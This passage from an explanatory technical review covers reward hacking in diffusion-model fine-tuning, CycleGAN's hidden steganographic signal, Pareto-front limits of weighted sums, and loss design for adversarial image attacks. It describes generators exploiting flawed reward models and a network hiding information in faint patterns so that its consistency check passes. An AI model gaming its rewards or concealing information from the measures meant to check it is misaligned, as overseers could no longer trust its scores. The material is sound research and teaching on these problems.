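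An added reward can also be unreliable. Ba and colleagues tested how accurately several reward models predicted human choices, and the results ranged from 60% for CLIP to 88% for HP. They argue that the less accurate models are easier to exploit. Their training method uses a vision-language model to detect early signs of collapse, then drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

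Ba and colleagues also argue that weighted sums of rewards only partly suppress hacking, because the best achievable score differs between prompts. A common training loss is C − (weighted sum of rewards), with the same constant C for every prompt. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so it can't be what makes the generator over-optimise. But the worry is reasonable. If the pictures for some prompt are already about as good as they can be, an optimiser can only keep raising the score by exploiting errors in the rewards. Ba and colleagues instead generate many pictures for each prompt in advance and use the Pareto front of their scores as the target. Human raters preferred the results nearly 80% of the time.

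### Limiting how far the generator moves

A designer who can't identify which quality is missing from the reward may try using a KL penalty to keep the generator close to its original behaviour. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that this penalty delays reward hacking but doesn't change the kind of hacking that occurs.

One training method uses a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished picture, so that each denoising step gets its own feedback. One of the rewards used was GenEval, which runs object detectors on the finished picture and gives a score of 1 if all the required objects, counts and colours are present and 0 otherwise. From very early in training on GenEval alone, the generator often produced the right objects with little or no background. With preference rewards such as HPS, reward hacking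 instead made the pictures converge on a few recurring styles and colours.

A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but when Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without it at similar reward levels, they saw much the same faults. They describe this result without measurements. The result makes sense because the penalty depends on how unlikely a picture was under the original model, not on whether the change is an improvement. An empty background is therefore penalised no more than an equally unlikely but beautiful one.

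The penalty can still be useful if it stops training at a good point, which may be why it helped in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test. But stopping training early could have the same effect, and Liang and colleagues recommend doing that.

Adding HPS, a human preference score, to GenEval restored the backgrounds while keeping the required objects. HPS falls when backgrounds disappear, presumably because people prefer pictures that have them. Hacking was milder and started later, but it could still dominate with enough training.

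Some of that benefit may come from slower progress. When CLIP, HPS and GenEval were weighted equally, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a GenEval score of 0.50 after 300 iterations, compared with 0.64 when GenEval was the only reward. HPS and CLIP scores also ended lower than in their single-reward runs. Liang and colleagues matched reward levels when they judged the KL penalty, but the published comparison between single and joint rewards doesn't. Still, the return of whole backgrounds suggests that the second reward changed what the generator was learning as well as how fast it learned.

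The critic worked better when it predicted each reward separately, scoring 0.50 on GenEval compared with 0.42 when it made one shared prediction for all the rewards. The rewards were still optimised together in one training run, so this is a much smaller change than optimising them in stages, and is more like normalising each reward separately.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to adversarial attacks, where the generator stays fixed and the optimiser adjusts the noise from which a single picture is generated. To make the conflict between reward and prompt easy to see, they asked for a black animal while rewarding brightness. An earlier method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), produced pictures that were far too white to be realistic. With a reward for darkness, it produced almost completely black pictures that left out the white cat in the prompt. With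 a reward for small file size, the result was nearly blank.

DNO already included a penalty for unusual noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that this controls the wrong thing, since a small change in the noise can greatly change the picture. Their own method, MIRA, instead minimises

−reward + β × (estimated KL between pictures from the new noise and pictures from the original noise).

The table gives average rewards over 45 animal prompts and how often GPT-4o preferred each method's picture to one from the unmodified generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

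| Method | Aesthetic score | Preferred to original | Brightness | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5.37 | – | −0.12 | – |
| DNO | 9.04 | 42% | 0.95 | 76% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60% | 0.81 | 91% |

DNO clearly hacked the aesthetic score, which rose greatly even though the judge preferred the original picture more often than not. MIRA avoided this mainly by making a much smaller change, and it raised the score by only about 8% as much as DNO did. Picking the best of 50 ordinary pictures reached a higher aesthetic score than MIRA, 6.11, in about a third of the time.

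The brightness result is more interesting because MIRA kept about 87% of DNO's gain in brightness and produced pictures that the judge liked much more. A penalty on the pictures themselves may therefore do more than limit the amount of optimisation, which would go somewhat beyond what Liang and colleagues observed. But this evidence is weakened by the judge's instructions, which told GPT-4o to avoid pictures that were completely white or black, overly vibrant or unnaturally lit. DNO tends to produce these faults. In a study with 100 human volunteers, who received no such list, MIRA won 80% of the comparisons with DNO on the aesthetic reward, but only 56% with a newer generator, SDXL, and HPS as the reward.

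### Meeting a measure in an unintended way

An older example shows that an optimiser can satisfy two objectives at once and still defeat their purpose. CycleGAN is a method for translating pictures from one style to another without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.)

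CycleGAN trains two networks together. The first, F, turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and the second, G, turns a map into a photograph. One loss uses additional networks to check that the outputs look like real maps and real photographs. The other, called cycle consistency, checks that a round trip returns the original:

cycle loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where y is a map. The designers hoped that F would draw a map of the place in the photograph, since G would otherwise have no way to recover it.

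An ordinary map can't satisfy both losses, because it doesn't show details such as the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the dots reappeared exactly in the reconstruction.

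Chu and colleagues found the missing information by increasing the local contrast of the map, which revealed fine variations in areas that looked empty. To confirm that G was using these variations, they added noise to the map before reconstruction. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as larger amounts did. JPEG compression also destroyed the hidden information. Smoother noise, which varied slowly across the picture, had little effect, so G got most of its information from the fine pattern and not from the visible roads and buildings.

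Chu and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. Starting from almost any map, they used gradient descent to find a faint pattern that made G output a photograph of their choice. This is an adversarial attack on G, and its objective has nearly the same form as the cycle loss. CycleGAN training therefore amounts to F attacking G. Unlike a classifier under attack, G is also trained to lower the cycle loss, so it becomes easier to attack. The pattern needed for a convincing attack shrank as training went on.

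Neither loss required the information to be in the visible content of the map. Both losses were low here, so the problem wasn't a bad trade-off between them, and raising either weight wouldn't have added the missing requirement. If anything, a heavier cycle loss would have encouraged more hidden detail.

One fix is to make the translation robust to small perturbations, so that the hidden pattern becomes useless. *StegoGAN* (2024) reports that later researchers did this, or replaced the reconstruction loss with one that compares inputs and outputs less literally. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for details it can't show, so that F no longer has to hide them.

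Reward models have a similar weakness. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack on the reward model. A reward is "sharp" at a picture if a tiny change to the picture can greatly lower the score. A high score that depends on such fine details may not reflect anything a person would see. They therefore replace the reward r(x) with the lowest reward among pictures very close to x. They approximate it with one small step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest:

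flattened reward ≈ r(x − ρ × ∇r(x) ÷ ‖∇r(x)‖).

Kim and Sim apply a similar small change to the generator's weights. In one test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary training on HPS raised that score from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With both changes, HPS reached 32.0 and PickScore 21.5. They also report that PickScore fell as sharpness rose during training, with a correlation of −0.80. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because any two quantities that drift steadily during one training run will be correlated. The improvement across several scores better supports their method, which repairs a bad measure without adding an objective or separating existing ones.

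### Why separating the rewards wouldn't fix these failures

If Hong and colleagues had trained Janus-Pro on Grounding DINO first and HPS afterwards, neither stage would have rewarded the generator for drawing a chair with the right number of legs, because neither reward measures that. They didn't run this experiment, so the conclusion is an inference from what the rewards measure, but the diagnostic pairs support it. Changing the order of the rewards doesn't help if neither one scores a clean picture higher than a faulty one.

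The earlier example of nine units split over three attributes shows the same thing. If the score omits the third attribute, optimising the first two in sequence can't beat optimising them together, because the third still gets no units. Adding the third attribute to the joint score helps even at a quarter of the correct weight, unless the new measure is as bad as the faulty gauge.

Staging could still reduce the damage indirectly, because a short second stage would give the generator less time to exploit its reward, as early stopping does. Staging might also avoid problems caused by joint training, such as one reward dominating the other, which seems to have happened when Hong and colleagues combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

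CycleGAN differs slightly because separating the objectives could remove the hidden signal. If F were trained only to produce realistic maps, and G then learned to reconstruct photographs while F stayed fixed, training would not reward F for hiding information. But it also would not reward F for drawing the place in the photograph, which was the purpose of the cycle loss. If the second stage also trained F, the hidden signal could return.

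When the optimiser spoils an adversarial image, it matters whether the similarity score falls. If the score stays high, the attacker needs a better measure of similarity, and optimising the same score in a separate stage won't fix the measure. If the score falls, the measure has detected the damage, and the fault lies in how the optimiser combines similarity with attack success.

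## Why a weighted sum can run to an extreme

A weighted sum can favour extreme images even when both measures are accurate, and sometimes no choice of weights prevents this. Among the four invented candidates in the first section, the recoloured background scored 0.50 on both objectives, so its total is 0.50 under any weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, the faint change and the heavy blur each total 0.525. Any other weights raise one of those totals above 0.525, so the recoloured image never has the highest total. If it had scored 0.55 on both objectives, it would have had the highest total for attack weights between about 0.47 and 0.53.

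In the strict sense, this is a bad trade-off and not reward hacking, but it is one that changing the weights can't fix.

### Sliding a line against the front

Suppose each achievable image is a point on a chart, with its shortfall in attack success on the horizontal axis and its distortion on the vertical axis. Both are losses, so the ideal point is at the bottom left. For any fixed weights, images with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. Sliding the line towards the bottom left lowers the total, so the last achievable image it touches is the solution.

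If the Pareto front is convex, meaning that it bulges towards the ideal point, the line can stop at any point on the front, and tilting the line moves that point gradually along the curve. If the front bends the other way, a line through one of its middle points still has achievable images on its lower-left side, so it can slide further and stops only at one of the two ends. With more than two objectives, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, as *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains, but the limitation is the same.

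Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, show both cases with the same problem, losses and optimiser. They changed only the model, which determines the achievable combinations of losses. With one model, changing the weight moved the result smoothly along the front, but with the other, the results fell into two clusters, each with only one of the losses minimised. Researchers rarely plot the two losses against each other, so they could easily mistake this for a very sensitive weight that needs more tuning.

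A front can also bulge outwards in some places and bend inwards in others. Optimising a weighted sum then misses the points where the front bends inwards, and a small change in the weight can make the result jump from one side of an inward bend to the other.

### The cosine and sine example

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, adapt a simple example from Degrave and Korshunova. The optimiser chooses x between 0 and π/2 to minimise

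cos x + c × sin x,

where c is a weight of zero or more. We can read x as the amount of alteration, cos x as the shortfall in attack and sin x as the distortion. At x = 0, the photograph is untouched, with a shortfall of 1 and no distortion. At x = π/2, the attack succeeds completely but the picture is wrecked. Every x in between is on the Pareto front, because more alteration always lowers the shortfall and raises the distortion.

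The second derivative of the total is −(cos x + c × sin x), which is negative throughout the range, so the total is shaped like a hill and its lowest point must be at one end. The total equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. The minimum is therefore the wrecked picture when c is below 1 and the untouched one when c is above 1, with a tie at exactly 1. Changing c from 0.99 to 1.01 takes the distortion from 1 to 0. An attacker who would accept a distortion of 0.5 wants x = π/6, which no value of c gives.

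The score ranks some compromise below every other image. With c at 1, the image at π/4 has a total of 1.41, the highest possible.

Suppose instead that the shortfall is 1 − sin x and the distortion is 1 − cos x. The two ends are the same as before, but the front now bulges towards the ideal point. Raising c from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the chosen image's distortion only from 0.33 to 0.26, so changing the weight now shifts the trade-off gradually.

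In the first example, gradient descent's result also depends on where it starts, because it moves downhill from there without comparing the two ends. It reaches the untouched photograph if c is above the tangent of the starting x, and the wrecked one if c is below it. If it starts from x = 0.5, the result switches at a c of about 0.55 instead of 1. Degrave and Korshunova also note that, for concave fronts in general, changing the weight changes which starting points lead to which end. In this example, an optimiser that started from the untouched photograph would never leave it, for any positive weight. Real attacks do leave it, so the example only illustrates the geometry and doesn't model an actual attack.

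### When a correct weight exists

Suppose someone wants to minimise a loss f(x) while keeping another quantity g(x) at or below a limit ε. Ramirez and colleagues state the conditions under which a weighted sum can do this. If f and g are differentiable and convex over a convex domain, and x* is a solution inside that domain where the standard first-order conditions hold, then there is a weight λ* for which x* also minimises

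f(x) + λ* × g(x).

If f is strictly convex, x* is the only minimiser. It is a minimiser because the slopes of f and λ* × g cancel there, so their sum is flat, and a convex function is at its lowest wherever it is flat. In the cosine and sine example with a distortion limit of 0.5, the slopes also cancel, at a weight of about 0.58, but the flat point is a maximum of the sum.

Convexity in x is sufficient but not necessary. Neural-network losses are almost never convex in the network's parameters, yet the front can still be convex. *SURF* (2026) assumes "hidden convexity", meaning the objectives become convex after a suitable change of variables, and proves that a weighted sum then reaches every point on the front. This assumption is hard to check for a real network. Degrave and Korshunova warn that a loss that is convex in the model's output doesn't guarantee a convex front, because the front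 also depends on which outputs the model can produce.

Even when a correct weight exists, its value isn't obvious. In the example with the bulging front, a distortion limit of 0.2 requires a weight of 1.33, while a limit of 0.4 requires 0.75. These weights depend on the slope of the front at the solution, so finding them more or less requires solving the problem first. They also depend on units, so multiplying the attack loss by ten would make the correct weight ten times larger, although the images would be the same. This is one reason that, as Ramirez and colleagues argue, a weight that works for one model or task often fails on another. With several limits, the weights also have to be chosen jointly.

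Ramirez and colleagues illustrate how many training runs tuning can take. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connections active. Setting the weight in the sum to 0.001 left 84.5% active, and setting it to 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly tried a value between the closest weights on either side of the target, and on the seventh run reached 50.5%, within their tolerance of one percentage point. This is evidence that tuning can take repeated training, although the weighted sum could still produce the desired network. Missing the target did little harm, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

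The response was steeper in their other test, which required a classifier to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. A weight of 1 produced 54% with an accuracy of 99.5%, and the next weight they tried, 2.15, produced 75% with an accuracy of 74%. None of the 20 weights, which ranged from 0 to 100, gave exactly 70%, though Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found one that did. The probability rose through 54%, 75%, 89% and 95% as the weight grew, which looks more like high sensitivity to the weight than a jump between two extremes.

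### Combining the same scores differently

The flip in the cosine and sine example comes from adding the two scores linearly. Some other formulas optimise both scores together without this problem. The table shows the distortion of the chosen image under the original sum and two alternatives.

| Quantity to minimise | c = 0.9 | c = 1 | c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos x + c × sin x | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
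| cos⁴ x + c × sin⁴ x | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| The larger of cos x and c × sin x | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The second formula is still a weighted sum. Raising each score to the fourth power doesn't change which images are better on either objective, but it penalises large values much more heavily, which is enough to reverse the front's curve. Whether a front has a hollow therefore depends partly on the scale the designer chose for each measure.

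The third formula is the weighted maximum, also called Chebyshev scalarisation. It penalises whichever weighted loss is worse, so neglecting one objective doesn't help. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) reports that it can reach every point on a Pareto front, including the hollows. But it can be much harder to minimise than a weighted sum. For the planning problem in that paper, minimising the sum takes polynomial time, while minimising the maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Someone also still has to find the right weighting. *GaussianPSL* (2025) notes that each Pareto solution corresponds to a specific weighting, which is unknown in advance.

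### Experiments in which plain sums did well

Two large studies from 2022 found that methods designed to balance several objectives didn't regularly beat weighted sums, though they should have if hollows were common and important. Both studies concern multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, each with its own loss.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared the simplest sum, in which every loss has a weight of 1, with several specialised optimisers. Two of these were MGDA, which looks for a step that improves all the losses at once and stops when there isn't one, and PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's gradient. The tests covered overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 simulated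 robot tasks.

Kurin and colleagues found that no specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum once they added standard measures against overfitting and unstable training. The specialised optimisers were also much slower. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on the face data, and several others needed more than a week on the 50 robot tasks, compared with about 15 hours for the sum.

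Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised optimisers help mainly by reducing overfitting, which early stopping can also do. In their experiments, the plain sum without measures against overfitting quickly drove the training loss of every face task towards its minimum. The tasks therefore hardly conflicted during training, so the front had almost no trade-offs and no hollow that a weighted sum could miss.

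In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues used tasks that did conflict. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and kept the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity. They set the weights by changing each language's share of the training examples. Nine mixtures and six learning rates gave 54 models, which traced out a front of trade-offs. Every specialised optimiser gave a result on this front, so a suitable weight could reproduce it. In most runs, the weights these optimisers assigned barely changed during training, which helps to explain why.

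For translation from English into Romanian and French, a mixture of roughly 30% Romanian and 70% French examples did best on the test data for both languages, and the specialised optimisers did clearly worse. Xin and colleagues also got better results from weighted sums than from specialised optimisers on street scenes. On the face data, the choice of learning rate and other settings mattered far more than the choice of optimiser. Xin and colleagues suspect that specialised optimisers looked good in earlier studies because the weighted sum was tuned too little.

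These results are strong evidence against the idea that weighted sums usually collapse to an extreme. But Xin and colleagues compared weighted sums with other practical methods, not with the true Pareto front, which nobody knows for these models. If all the methods missed the same hollow in that front, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The researchers also studied only supervised learning, where the training data contain the right answers, and they describe their search over weights as computationally prohibitive.

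The weights also mattered in more recent tests. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on two driving datasets and measured the average change in performance relative to a separate network for each task.

| Method | NuScenes, two tasks | CityScapes, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14% worse | 10.62% worse |
| Best of 20 sets of weights | 0.44% better | 1.42% better |
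| GradNorm, a specialised optimiser | 1.07% worse | 12.11% worse |

On CityScapes, equal weights reduced the score for labelling parts of the scene from 66.7 to 54.2, and the best weights restored it to 66.3. The drop came from poor weights, but anyone who had tried only equal weights could have concluded that summing the objectives sacrificed one task for the others. Reporting the best of 20 attempts somewhat overstates how well the weighted sum performs, and the search takes 20 training runs. Yang and colleagues found that good weights tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size, and they used this pattern to choose weights within a single run.

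The poor result for equal weights on CityScapes seems to conflict with Kurin and colleagues' findings on street scenes. This may be partly because they chose the best stage of training separately for each measure, which could hide a conflict between tasks.

In a bias-reduction test, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method that can also reach hollows in the front. The two fronts looked similar, although the weighted sum needed more weight settings to cover its front. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that the theoretical limitation can be unimportant in practice.

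### A case where weighted sums miss the middle

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out exactly when a weighted sum can reach the whole front in a simple model. The model is a linear network that computes q shared features of its input and uses them to make a separate prediction for each of k tasks. If q is at least k, the network can match the best linear model on every task at once. The front is then a single point, which can be reached with any positive weights. They note that the same holds for nonlinear networks if they are wide enough.

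Conflict appears when q is smaller than k. With a single shared feature, the achievable results form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, and a good compromise may lie in a valley where several of them meet. A weighted sum can't find a compromise there, because optimising it amounts to sliding a flat plane until it touches the surfaces, and the plane can't reach the bottom of a valley.

Hu and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions about the front, that a weighted sum can reach every point on it if and only if the best linear predictions for the tasks can be made to have no negative correlations between them by reversing the signs of some predictions where needed. Reversing a sign is harmless because each task can multiply the shared feature by a negative number.

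The condition always holds with two tasks, since reversing one prediction makes a negative correlation positive. It can fail with three tasks, for example when one correlation is negative and the other two are positive. Reversing any prediction then changes the sign of two correlations, so at least one is always negative. For random predictions, the chance of meeting the condition falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

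To test this, Hu and colleagues used a network with one shared feature to predict three of the seven torques in a robot-arm dataset. They trained it with 100,000 random sets of task weights. The solutions gathered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, so they favoured one or two tasks, and a large central region stayed empty. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the empty region, given how many weightings they tried. MGDA and a variant of it both found balanced solutions there.

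The experiment shows that real data can produce the failure, but its model is far smaller and simpler than the networks in the other studies. Hu and colleagues accept Xin and colleagues' results and object only to the theory behind them, because a theorem about convex losses can't explain why weighted sums work for modern networks. Hu and colleagues' own theorem doesn't support the extreme-solution argument for two objectives, because in that case the weighted sum reaches the whole front in their model. An image attack isn't a linear regression, so the theorem doesn't show whether the same is true for adversarial images.

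### Averages can fill the hollow

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose picking one of two trained networks at random for each prediction. The average losses of the mixture lie on the straight line between those of the two networks, so mixing fills in any hollow. In the cosine and sine example, tossing a coin between the untouched photograph and the wrecked one gives an average of 0.5 for both shortfall and distortion, compared with 0.71 for both in the single image at π/4.

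Someone who cares only about averages should therefore prefer the coin toss to the image in the middle, and maximising the weighted sum correctly excludes that image. But an attacker needs one image that does well on both objectives, and a mixture of useless images doesn't provide one. Even when only averages matter, the weight doesn't control the result precisely, because at c = 1 every mixture of the two ends has the same total.

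This also affects reward tuning, where the reward is an average over many outputs. Most studies that train language models on several rewards still combine them into one number, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). *Dynamic Reward Weighting* argues that fixed weights miss parts of the front because average rewards depend on a model's parameters in a highly nonlinear way, but nonlinearity alone doesn't imply this. A model that can produce any mixture of outputs has no hollows in its front of average rewards, so a hollow would have to come from limits on what the network can represent. Training could still get stuck at an extreme for other reasons.

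### What must hold for the argument to apply

The shape of the front can explain a spoiled image only if four conditions hold. Causing a wrong label must conflict with preserving the picture for the particular generator or attack. The front must bend away from the ideal point around the compromise the attacker wants. The attacker must care about each image, not just the average. The optimiser must also run long enough to reach an end of the front, because an attack that stops early may leave an image between the two ends even when the front bends this way.

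The whole front is usually unknown, but an attacker can run the same attack with many closely spaced weights and several starting points, then plot attack success against similarity for individual images. The argument would be supported if the results jump between two clusters, with nothing between them however small the change in weight, and especially if another method finds acceptable images in the gap. If the results change steadily, even if steeply, the problem is the choice of weight. One spoiled image at one weight isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

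## What goes wrong when attack success and similarity are added

An attack can also spoil an image because the loss used as a proxy for attack success keeps rising after the classifier has misclassified the image. This can happen whatever the shape of the front, and a more accurate similarity measure won't prevent it.

### A loss that keeps rising after success

A reward of 1 when the classifier mislabels an image and 0 when it doesn't would measure attack success accurately. But this reward is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives the optimiser no direction. Jiang and colleagues reject such a reward as too sparse to optimise and use the usual substitute, cross-entropy, which the attacker tries to raise. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

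With only two labels, the classifier is wrong once p drops below 0.5. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.5 raises the loss by 0.68 and brings the attack to the point of success. Lowering p further to 0.0001 raises the loss by another 8.52, more than 90% of the total increase, even though the attack has already succeeded.

The slope of the loss has the same problem. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With two labels, let m be the correct label's logit minus the other one. Then

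cross-entropy = log(1 + e^(−m)),

and the classifier is wrong when m is negative. Lowering m slightly raises the loss by about 0.007 per unit when m is 5, by 0.5 per unit when m is 0, and by 0.99 per unit when m is −5. The loss therefore pushes hardest for further damage when the classifier is already wrong, and it has no upper limit.

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that a loss without a limit can dominate the sum. This seems especially risky if the similarity measure has a limited range, as SSIM does. Ruining the picture can then change the sum by at most a fixed amount, while the attack loss may keep rising beyond that amount.

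The problem is much smaller in a targeted attack, where the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and lowers −log(probability of that label). Once that probability reaches 0.5, the loss can fall by only another 0.69.

The extra damage can be useful to an attacker who has only a surrogate classifier. Making that classifier wrong by a wide margin may make other classifiers wrong too. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lets the attacker choose this margin and stops rewarding anything beyond it, whereas plain cross-entropy keeps rewarding a wider margin.

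This is reward hacking in the strict sense used earlier, because the score measures one of the two qualities badly. The case is unusual because the right weight for a particular image can compensate for the bad measure, but each image needs a different weight.

### A toy model

The following model is only illustrative. An attack chooses a single number, the distortion d, to maximise

2d − λd²,

where 2d is the attack reward and λ is the weight on the similarity penalty. The slope is 2 − 2λd, so the best choice is d = 1/λ. The point at which the classifier goes wrong doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation.

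Suppose the classifier mislabels image A once the distortion d reaches 0.5, and image B once d reaches 2. With λ at 1, both images get a distortion of 1. Image A gets twice the distortion it needs because its total keeps rising after the attack succeeds, from 0.75 at d = 0.5 to 1 at d = 1. Image B is distorted, but the classifier still labels it correctly.

Lowering λ to 0.5 fools the classifier on both images, but image A now has four times the distortion it needs. A better solution is to cap the attack reward so that it stops growing once the attack succeeds. The table shows the distortion chosen with and without this cap.

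| λ | Images A and B, no cap | Image A, capped | Image B, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (attack fails) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (attack fails) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

With the cap, any λ of 0.5 or less gives both images exactly the distortion they need. Without it, no single λ does.

The form of the penalty also matters. If it is λd instead of λd², the total is (2 − λ) × d, so the best d is zero when λ is above 2 and the largest distortion allowed when λ is below 2. If the largest allowed is 4, changing λ from 2.1 to 1.9 takes both images from no distortion to a distortion of 4. This resembles the jump between the ends of a front that bends the wrong way, but capping the reward is enough to fix it. With the cap and λ at 1.9, A gets a distortion of 0.5 and B gets 2.

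### Images with no quality term

If λ is zero, the score doesn't penalise damage to the picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) studied a similar case in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to images and keeps the ones that score best. The score was the classifier's confidence in a label, with no original photograph to preserve and no measure of quality.

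With a classifier of handwritten digits, each run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. People couldn't recognise any digits in them.

A photograph classifier with 1,000 labels was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although the images for 45 labels reached at least 99%. Encoding the images in a way that favours symmetry and repetition raised the median to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The classifier's confidence was then similar to its confidence on natural photographs, but the images were still unrecognisable.

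On a website where users choose which images survive, people had used the same encoding to evolve pictures that both they and the classifier could recognise. The encoding could therefore produce recognisable images, but the score did not reward recognisability. An image needed only the features that distinguish its label from the others, so the image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated the same pattern, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly.

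Adding a distance term keeps the result close to the starting image but doesn't ensure that it's recognisable. Carlini and Wagner started from an entirely black image and found the smallest changes that made a classifier label it as each of the ten digits, yet none of the results looked like a digit.

### Searching for a weight for each image

Carlini and Wagner write that Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial images, wanted to find the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. The constraint on the label is hard to handle directly because a classifier's label depends on the pixels in a complicated way. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of squared distance and a classification loss, such as cross-entropy, and searched for a weight that worked.

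Carlini and Wagner kept the sum but changed the loss. They minimise

squared distance + c × max(highest other logit − target logit, 0),

where the target is the label the attacker wants. The second term is zero once the target has the highest logit, so from then on only the distance matters. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) identifies this loss as the only difference between the two formulations.

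They compared seven attack losses on handwritten digits. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but with about 25% more distortion than the capped logit loss on randomly chosen targets. They describe cross-entropy as the worst of the seven, although three of the others failed on roughly half the images.

They attribute the problem to cross-entropy's uneven slope, not to unbounded growth, since the loss levels off in the targeted attacks they study. The average slope was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial image, or about 500,000 times steeper. A weight large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large later, when gradient descent takes whatever direction most easily lowers the attack loss and largely ignores distance. The logits change much more evenly between the two images, so a single weight can work throughout.

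The weight still matters after this change. In their tests on digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the distortion grew. In the toy model, a very heavy attack term does no harm once the reward has a cap, because the optimiser always finds the best d. But gradient descent on a real image can start in a poor direction and never recover.

Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works for each image, trying 20 values with up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each. For 70% of images, the smallest working value gave a distortion within 5% of the best they found, and for 98% it was within 30%. They explain that a small c makes gradient descent reduce both terms together instead of dealing with one first, which contradicts the case for separating them.

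Rony and colleagues later ran this attack on handwritten digits and plotted the best weight for each image. The weights ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000, so no fixed weight could have suited all the images. The best weight also changed with the classifier, and was often higher for adversarially trained classifiers.

The attack did very well by the measure it used. Carlini and Wagner report that it succeeded on every image they tested from ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, with an average distortion of 0.32 when any wrong label counted as success. DeepFool, an earlier attack, needed 0.91. Distortion here is the square root of the sum of squared changes, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. Each of these images has roughly 268,000 such values, so a distortion of 0.32 means a typical change of about a sixth of one brightness level per value.

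This is strong evidence that adding the two objectives needn't degrade the image. But the attack relies on full access to the classifier, a capped loss and a compute-heavy search, and it was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks.

### Fixing the distortion in advance

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, removed distance from the score. The attacker sets a limit ε on the change to any pixel and maximises the classification loss within it. Each step of the attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every pixel a small amount in the direction that raises the loss, then resets any pixel that has gone past the limit to the nearest allowed value. Because the attack optimises only the loss, it needs no weight to balance attack success against similarity.

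For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the limit was 8 brightness levels out of 255, with 7 steps during training and 20 in the hardest test. The 20-step attack lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, even though they had trained the classifier to resist such attacks.

The optimisation was also stable. For several images, attacks started from 100,000 random points within the limit reached similar final losses, with no extreme outliers, although the altered images were clearly different from one another. The loss also levelled off after a few steps, so the limit kept the unbounded loss under control.

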